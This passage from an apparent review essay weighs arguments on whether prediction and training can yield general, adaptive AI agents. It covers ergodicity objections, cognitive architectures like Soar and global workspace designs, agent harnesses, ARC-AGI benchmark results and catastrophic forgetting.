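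Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds players who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average. But a typical player, who wins half the rounds, has 52 cents left. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

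Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life isn't ergodic, so a system will always meet situations after training that its training data didn't cover. A low average loss in training therefore wouldn't guarantee good performance later.

There is indeed no guarantee, but some non-ergodic processes can be learned. The gamble's rule never changes, so anyone who watches enough rounds can learn it. The biased coins from the discussion of Bayesian inference are also non-ergodic, because one coin may give 80% heads however long someone flips it, while the average across all coins is 50%. A network can still learn to predict them. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that human situations change in ways that no learner could infer from past experience and the current context.

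Landgrebe and Smith suspect that impressive benchmark scores mostly reflect overlap between test and training data. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, after finding that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But some flaws made the test reject correct solutions, so models looked worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. They still predict that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. A proof of an open conjecture is such a sequence, although mathematics, unlike much of life, has fixed rules.

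### Acting on an imperfect model

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies mainly to Landgrebe and Smith's premise that a machine would need an adequate model of the brain. They seem to mean a nearly perfect model, but people act without perfect models of themselves or of the world. A balloonist doesn't need to know where every atom of air is, and would only be distracted by knowing. Similarly, a self-driving car doesn't have to predict everything on the road, and Rapaport would judge it by whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

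Landgrebe and Smith themselves allow for partial models. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's partial imitation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison helps Rapaport's case, because forecasts are useful even though the weather is a complex system that nobody can predict perfectly.

Another reply is that the brain is a physical object, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer: the simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody could measure. But Rapaport's argument doesn't depend on such a simulation, because a machine could be intelligent without copying any particular brain.

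Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith move from "no known mathematics can do this" to "no mathematics ever could". Alan Turing proved that no program can decide whether any given program will eventually stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction and rely partly on the opinion of eminent physicists that the necessary mathematics will never exist. However, Rapaport doesn't show how good a partial model has to be. An imperfect model may be good enough for conversation but not for running a power station.

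### Guarantees and existing systems

If repaired, the proof by van Rooij and colleagues would show that no fast method can reliably find human-like programs as situations become more complex. Nobody could then claim a mathematical guarantee that general intelligence will arrive, and Guerzhoy agrees that no such guarantee exists today. But the proof wouldn't establish how good any particular program is, which people can test once the program exists. Evolution produced human minds without a guarantee of success, and a training run might also produce a capable system without one.

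Roitblat's argument describes how people and machines divided the work in 2025, and it doesn't depend on guarantees. Developers can change that division by having systems do more of the problem framing.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument matters most in practice, because the world changes after training. Like the model that got tied votes wrong, a system can do well in a long test and then fail often once a kind of task the test left out becomes common. This is a good reason to keep testing systems and to limit what they do unsupervised. But the argument doesn't show that a system will fail on new kinds of task, which is a question for experiments.

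## What cognitive architectures add to a learned model

Training might give a system every human skill without connecting them. Researchers who build cognitive architectures think a mind gets its unity from fixed parts that all its skills share, such as one working memory and one procedure for choosing the next action. They argue that a training objective rewards a system for doing well on its tasks but doesn't require its abilities to work together. LeCun's six-module design is a recent example of this approach.

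### Newell's case for a unified theory

In the 1970s Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, argued that good experiments and separate small theories would never produce an understanding of the mind. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) traces the search for theories of cognition as a whole to this argument. Suppose a driver is making a difficult turn when a passenger asks about last week's film. Accurate but separate theories of memory and steering don't explain what the driver does next, because that depends on how remembering and steering interact.

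*Anatomy of a Task* quotes Newell's 1990 call for a theory with a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior". Newell's research group had already built a candidate, a program called Soar. Its best-known rival is ACT-R, which psychologists use to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make.

### The Common Model of Cognition

By 2017 several architectures had become so similar that John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described their shared design as a Common Model of Cognition. It has these parts:

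- Perception and motor modules connect the agent to its surroundings.
- Working memory holds the information that the agent is using now.
- Declarative memory stores facts and experiences for the long term.
- Procedural memory stores skills, usually as rules of the form "if this is in working memory, do that".

A decision cycle of about 50 milliseconds connects the modules. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one action, such as recalling a fact or moving a hand, based on the contents of working memory. A one-second decision therefore takes about 20 cycles. Although the modules can run in parallel, the agent selects only one action at a time and every skill reads from the same working memory, which is supposed to make the agent unified.

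Brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks showed patterns of activity consistent with the model's modules and the connections between them. This supports the model as a description of people, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent needs the same parts. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the architectures' agreement is good evidence. Their doubt is reasonable because the designs aren't independent. Laird and Rosenbloom, for instance, both helped to develop Soar, which began in Newell's group.

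### A puzzle in Soar

*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates Soar's decision cycle with the water-jug puzzle. In one version, an agent has a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap, and must measure out one litre. The shortest solution takes four steps: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

Soar takes each step in a cycle of five phases, which *Score* (2023) describes:

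1. **Input.** Perception updates working memory, which now records that both jugs are empty.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the situation fires. One rule proposes filling the large jug and another proposes filling the small one.
3. **Decision.** Soar compares the proposals, using any preferences that its rules have supplied, and selects one.
4. **Application.** Soar applies the selected operator, which is its term for a step that changes the state of the problem.
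5. **Output.** Soar sends any resulting command to the motor system.

At the start of the puzzle, the agent has two proposals and no preference between them, so the decision phase fails and reaches an impasse. Soar then creates a substate, a smaller problem that records the reason for the impasse and a link to the original problem. It runs the same decision cycle inside the substate to work out which jug to fill. With suitable rules, it can simulate both options and find that starting with the large jug takes at least six steps. Soar passes the preference for the small jug back to the original problem and deletes the substate.

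A process called chunking then turns the result into a permanent rule: if both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre, prefer to fill the small jug. The next time this situation arises, the rule fires during elaboration and prevents the impasse. Soar has learned from a single experience without gradient descent. Because it did not alter any other rule, it avoids the overwriting of old skills that Ibias blames on loss-driven training. But somebody first had to write the rules that represent jugs and propose ways of using them, whereas a language model gets comparable knowledge about thousands of subjects from text.

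ACT-R relies more on numbers. It gives each stored fact an activation, which depends on how long ago the agent used it. If the past uses were *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on seconds ago, the standard formula is

$$A = \ln\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}$$

and the time needed to recall the fact is proportional to *e*<sup>−A</sup>. A fact last used 100 seconds ago gives a sum of 0.1. If the agent also used it 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.3, so recall is three times as fast. Rules have a learned utility, which determines which of several matching rules the agent applies.

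### Competition for a global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, explains how the mind integrates the work of many specialised processes. The processes run in parallel and compete to put their information into a small workspace, which broadcasts the winning content to all of them, including those for memory, language and action. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the theory with an experiment in which people count the passes in a basketball video and often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Counting gives the passes priority, so information about the gorilla may lose the competition and never reach the processes that could report it.

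The theory is mainly about consciousness, but its mechanism would also be useful for combining skills. Linking 100 processes directly to one another would take 4,950 connections, but linking each to a shared workspace takes only 100. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) contrasts a workspace with a blackboard, an older design where programs post partial results in a shared place. Programs have to keep checking a blackboard, whereas a workspace broadcasts to all of them and can prompt any of them to act.

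### Workspace agents and ordinary networks

*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024) compared a workspace agent with an ordinary recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Each agent had to find an object, such as a dripping tap, in a simulated building by sight and sound. The sound could stop early, so the agent had to remember where the sound had come from. Both agents learned by imitating a perfect guide. In the workspace agent, sight, sound and the previous memory competed for a place in working memory, which then fed back into the processing of new sights and sounds.

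The workspace agent found the object about 80% of the time at almost every memory size. The ordinary network found it a little over 60% of the time with a small memory, but matched the workspace agent with a larger one. The workspace therefore made better use of limited memory, but didn't let the agent learn anything that the ordinary network couldn't. Dossa and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple to show larger benefits.

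*Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) reports a bigger difference in learning speed. The agent had to move a shape to the centre of an image and turn it upright. A workspace combined the image with a list of the shape's properties, and the agent practised in a learned model of the world. It performed well after about 20,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for similar agents without a workspace, but its final performance was slightly worse than that of Dreamer, the best-known rival.

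The workspace agent also kept working when the researchers removed either the image or the list, while the agents without a workspace failed. But the researchers told the workspace which input to ignore, so the agent didn't have to detect that an input was missing. They had also trained the workspace beforehand on random samples from the same simple environment.

Building a workspace into a network doesn't ensure that the network uses it to combine knowledge. He and Wu (2026) tested this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* with a small language model in which one module tracked who held each object and another tracked where each person was. In one example, Jeff is holding the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. The researchers replaced the first module's message with its message from a different example, in which Bill is holding the football in the kitchen. They then looked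 at how the model answered "Where is the football?"

| Answer | What the second module did with the message |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored it |
| Kitchen | Passed on an answer that the first module had worked out |
| Hospital | Learned that Bill had the football and looked up Bill in its own memory |

In the four main models, 97% of the answers were of the "hospital" kind, so they did combine knowledge from two modules. Switching off the workspace cut their accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 percentage points. But another model with a workspace barely used it. And of two models that differed only in their training data, one combined knowledge while the other only passed on answers. A fixed structure can therefore make integration possible, but training determines whether it happens.

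### A workspace that nobody built

Dossa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Transformers lack the overall structure of a system with a global workspace. Two years later, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training had produced something that works like a global workspace.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how strongly a pattern of internal activity affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. The model can report what is in the J-space, hold a concept there on request, and use it for the unwritten steps of its reasoning. Different processes can also use the same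 content. For example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more demanding forms of reasoning. In a commentary on the result, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory's account of the brain, find several close similarities to the human workspace. Anthropic revised its paper partly in response to their questions, and they discussed the work with one of its authors during that revision, so the commentary isn't a fully independent check.

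If the finding holds up, it seriously weakens the claim that integration requires a designed structure. It is less relevant to goals that must last for weeks, because a pattern of activity inside the network disappears unless something records it.

### Language-model agents as cognitive architectures

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) uses the older architectures to describe language-model agents. In its framework, CoALA, the language model replaces the rules in procedural memory. It proposes what to do next based on the contents of working memory, using probabilities instead of fixed conditions. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) summarises CoALA's decision cycle as propose, evaluate, select and execute.

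Some actions affect the agent's own memory and others affect the world. For example, a coding agent might retrieve a note about a project's tests, reason about the cause of a bug, edit a file and save a note about what worked.

| Part of the architecture | In a language-model agent | Learned or programmed |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window, which is the text that the model can take in at once | Engineers set the limit, and the model learns how to use the contents |
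| Declarative memory | Facts in the weights, and stored notes | The model learns the facts, and engineers provide the storage |
| Procedural memory | Skills in the weights, and saved code or instructions | Mostly learned |
| Perception and action | Image processing, web search and other tools | Image processing is learned, and most tools are programmed |
| Decision cycle | A loop that calls the model, carries out its action and returns the result | The loop is programmed, and the choices are learned |

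The match is inexact in places. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that CoALA lacks separate rules for updating facts and experiences. An agent should keep a research finding until better evidence replaces it, but its memory of a correction a user made yesterday should fade unless the correction becomes a lasting habit.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialised systems. Most of the old mechanisms now have some counterpart in the newer systems, including memory systems that learn from results what to store, but the connections between these mechanisms are usually missing. Some agents can classify an error, return to an earlier state or write themselves advice after a failure, but no system in the review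 has Soar's complete sequence, in which a particular kind of impasse opens a separate sub-problem and the solution becomes a rule that applies only under the right conditions.

Commitment to a goal is another gap. In belief-desire-intention architectures, which date from the 1980s, an agent keeps an intention until a specified condition gives the agent reason to reconsider. A current agent can store "finish the report" in a task list or hand the task to another agent. But Fan and Lan found no general mechanism for also tracking when the agent should continue, delegate, suspend or abandon the goal. No second person independently checked their ratings of the systems, and they don't claim that filling these gaps would improve performance.

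Researchers have also put a language model inside an older architecture. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system based on Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a rule, so the system doesn't have to repeat the query. The language model supplies broad knowledge that Soar lacks. Chunking lets the combined system keep learning while the model's weights stay fixed, but it can also turn a wrong answer into a permanent rule.

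### Two readings of the added parts

A model with fixed weights and a limited context window can't remember last month's conversation, however well it predicts text, unless something outside the network stores it. Engineers have had to add memory, tools and a decision loop, which are much the same parts that the Common Model contains. Prediction alone therefore isn't enough for storage, but this doesn't show that people must also design the rules for what to remember, when to plan and which goal to pursue, since a model might learn those.

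*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the main reason to expect that prediction and optimisation will produce a unified, general agent. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that methods that use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. Deep search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten knowledge-based ones in a competition in the 1970s. Sutton sees a similar pattern in computer vision and in Go, where the change came about 20 years after chess. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then limits progress and takes up researchers' time. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" eventually fails.

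Sutton's lesson is a better argument against hand-written knowledge than against every fixed part of a system. It seems to count against cognitive architectures because they start from theories of human thought, but Sutton also wants researchers to build in general methods for discovering things. Soar's decision cycle could be one, since it contains no knowledge of jugs. Sutton's own examples also keep some structure. Chess programs had hand-written search procedures, and image networks still rely on the inductive bias that suited the ImageNet network to photographs.

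If the structure a harness adds supplies something that training can't, it should remain valuable as models improve. If Sutton is right instead, a simple harness should come to work almost as well as an elaborate one, and learned components should replace hand-written rules.

### Harnesses and stronger models

Results on software repair mostly support Sutton. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

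Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend in *Beyond the Model*. Replacing the same simple harness with the elaborate one added 13.6 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain shrank only partly because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix. The share of failures that the elaborate harness removed also fell, from 29% to 16%.

Larger and less familiar tasks show the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on ProgramBench, which asks an agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently benefited from an elaborate harness. The researchers then added parts to a simple harness one at a time. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the strongest model from each of two families.

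| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the agent's history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Shortening the history more than halved the text the models had to process, but it probably removed details they needed later. Hand-written rules for forgetting can therefore do harm, as Sutton would expect. General-purpose helper agents also lowered the scores. But specialised helpers, which people built using knowledge of a particular kind of task, raised the scores and gave the largest gain of any single part. Sutton would predict that this gain will disappear as models improve. The experiment can't test that, and the models ran without extended reasoning, which might already have replaced some of the help.

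The choice of harness also matters outside software. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that need several steps and tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) started from the hypothesis that the strongest models would depend least on their harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reported that the choice of harness changed the same model's score by up to 28 percentage points, and that the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

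A harness can also change how many tokens an agent uses, even when it hardly affects success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

The view that the useful structure changes as models improve fits these results better than either simple reading. As models master a kind of task, they need less help with it, and people then give them harder tasks on which new structure is useful. Learning is also starting to shape the structure itself. Fan and Lan describe systems that learn when to store and retrieve memories, and others, such as ADAS and AFlow, that search automatically for better agent designs.

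*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues against leaving the design entirely to such searches. Researchers in cognitive science and AI have spent decades finding out which designs suit which problems, and people can understand those designs more easily than arbitrary ones. An automatic search could still start from these designs and change whatever doesn't help. It would then keep Newell's parts only where they improved the results.

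## How well trained systems adapt to new tasks

Coding agents are trained on enormous amounts of software, so their success doesn't show how well they would handle a task unlike anything in their training. Learning such tasks quickly is the last of the four marks of unified, fluid agency, and it needs a different kind of test.

### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like. They can build in knowledge of the task or supply more practice. A program that stored the best reply to every chess position would play perfectly but couldn't learn draughts. Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knew and how much experience it needed. Without its weighting terms, the formula is

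$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that a learner couldn't derive from the shortest program that fits its training examples. Prior knowledge is the share that the system had at the start. Experience is the information about the solution that the system received while learning. Information that it failed to absorb counts again if it is repeated.

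Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.6/0.6, or 1. The second needs the same lessons many times, for a total experience of 2.8, and scores 0.6/3.0, or 0.2.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on shortest programs, as Solomonoff's mixture does. Chollet designed his ARC tests to control them instead. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and can move, and come with very few examples. But a test's designers can't control what a system has practised beforehand.

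### Puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, consists of puzzles with pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this miniature puzzle of the same kind, each digit is a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1             Example 2                 Test
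2 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0 5     0 0 0 5       5 5 5
0 0 0  →  2 0 0       3 0 0 5  →  0 0 3 5       0 0 0  →  ?
5 5 5     5 5 5       0 0 0 5     0 0 0 5       0 0 0

0 4 0
```

The rule "move down one cell" fits the first example but not the second, where the coloured cell moves two cells to the right. The rule "move towards the line of 5s until you touch it" fits both, so in the test grid the 4 must move up two cells. Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30×30 cells.

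The language model GPT-3 scored 0% on these puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

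Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this rise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

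ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and keeps 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition.

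One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys and compare pictures to find out which shape they control and what blocks it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played the game with a harness that let it run code. The model first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then one for the rules of combat and one that predicted where the patrols would move. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on screen. Together, the programs were in effect a world model of a game with unfamiliar rules.

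### Scoring efficiency

A player could finish many games by trying everything, so the score depends on the number of actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions that the system took, the level's score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100% for a level, but not for a whole game. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

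Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.06 and 0. Weighting each score by its level number gives 4 out of 15, or 27%, even though the system finished four of the five levels.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can therefore reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The score thus measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is one of the quantities in Chollet's formula. Like the formula, it leaves out computing power.

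Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve every game on this test. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

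### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives official ARC-AGI-3 scores from 2026. The first six rows come from ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which is also the source for the standard-harness scores in the last two rows.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
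| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Reports in November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard harness, slightly below Faisal's figure. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7% for the model without naming the harness, but the Google and OpenAI models got the scores listed beside it with a provider adapter.

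In the spring, models often failed to form any usable idea of the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays alongside the models' reasoning and found, among other failures, that a model could finish a level without learning how the game worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so OpenAI suspected that the harness was partly responsible for its score of 7.8% on simple puzzles. Bigio and Sanders report in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when they turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. The model also produced a sixth as much text.

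### What each harness keeps

The two settings determine what the model still has available when it chooses its next move.

| Harness | What it keeps between moves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A record of recent moves, and notes that the model writes for itself | The model's private reasoning, and the oldest messages once the history grows too long |
| Provider adapter | The private reasoning as well, and a summary of the older part of a long history | Details that the summary leaves out |

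OpenAI calls the first setting retained reasoning and the second compaction. In July, the standard harness began deleting old messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 pictures. Some games last hundreds of moves.

Losing the private reasoning probably did more harm. After every move, the model had to work out the game again from its record of moves and a few brief notes. OpenAI found that when the model could see its earlier reasoning, it spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

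GPT-6 Astra did much better on the standard harness partly because it wrote better notes, using a compact notation it invented for each game. In one game, it recorded the position of every control and a plan to extend one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. Notes like these contain most of the information needed to choose the next move.

### Where the adaptation happens

The model's weights are the same with both harnesses and don't change during a game, so anything the model learns about a game must be in its context, which includes any retained reasoning. Xie and colleagues studied this kind of inference from a prompt on a much smaller scale, using an artificial language. The adapter improves the model's memory but adds no knowledge of the games.

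Constantin (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness. Constantin also objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

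The objection to that comparison is right, but the headline is overstated. On the same standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, while giving GPT-6 Astra the adapter raised its score by 37. A good memory is also of little use to a model that can't work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games even with retained reasoning and compaction.

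Surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the standard harness with its reasoning effort set to "low" (17.5%) than with it set to "none" (35.2%). The harness keeps the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning, so the model may have done better at "none" because it put more of its thinking into the notes.

Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is meant to measure. The adapter makes a model's situation more like a person's, since people don't forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize replies that the standard harness is the same for every company's model, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

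A harness can also do some of the adapting. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness supplied the model with strategies that people had worked out and that suited some games. Retained reasoning and compaction are different, because OpenAI designed them for general use and they contain no strategies for grid games.

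In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The method is general, but people chose it with games like these in mind. The 99% slightly overstates the system's performance, because when it scored below 80 on a game, it replayed the game with a stronger model and kept the better result.

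### What a perfect score shows

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. On unfamiliar games of this kind, the best trained systems now learn from less experience than the typical successful human player.

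That is the strongest evidence so far that prediction and reward can produce fluid adaptation. In March, the foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, argued that models could reason well only in domains where they had plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check their answers. The new evidence contradicts that claim, because the new games were meant to offer neither.

One weakness of this evidence is that developers could have trained models on many imitations of the public games, which have been available since March. The foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones to keep such practice from helping, but it had also tried to make the earlier tests resistant to memorisation. The score counts only actions in the game, so it leaves out this practice, which Chollet's formula would count as experience.

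The games are also limited in that their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize mentions these limits in explaining why it doesn't call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester.

### The competition results

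ARC Prize's annual competition tests cheaper systems, which have to run offline on limited hardware. According to Faisal, the results of 4 December show that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

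*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboards. It uses an open-weight model that Frieder compressed to fit on the permitted hardware. In the games, the agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files, which remain available when its context fills up. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so the agent learned each game entirely through its context and files.

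### Learning that lasts

After each ARC-AGI-3 game, the harness clears the context and the model's weights haven't changed, so the model carries nothing over to the next one. A person who had played 50 of these games would probably have picked up habits that helped with the next. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for learning across games, because it scores each game separately.

A system can store what it learns in several places, which differ in how long the learning lasts.

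| Method | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in context | The text the model can see and its internal activity | Until the harness clears the context |
| Notes and files | Stored text and programs | As long as someone keeps them and the model consults them |
| Test-time training | The weights | Usually until the task ends |
| Continual learning | The weights | Indefinitely |

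Files are the closest thing most agents have to long-term memory. They work well for facts and procedures that the agent can write down, but much less well for skills that are hard to describe, such as sensing which of a client's requests are urgent.

Continual learning aims to store new skills in a model's weights, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2. The network lost its ability to add 1 as it learned to add 2.

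Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one. For example, a model with two weights outputs *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and both weights start at 1. The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the model already does. The new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Gradient descent on the new task raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 3 but doesn't change *w*<sub>2</sub>, because the second input is 0. The model now gets the new task right but outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

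Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on both examples together would find them. So forgetting follows from minimising the loss on new data alone, not from minimising a loss as such, as Ibias argues. Mixing in old examples, which researchers call replay, is a common remedy. This is hard to do for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, since the developer can replay only a small sample and has to guess which skills are at risk. A model that kept changing after release would also differ from the one its developer tested.

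### Training during the test

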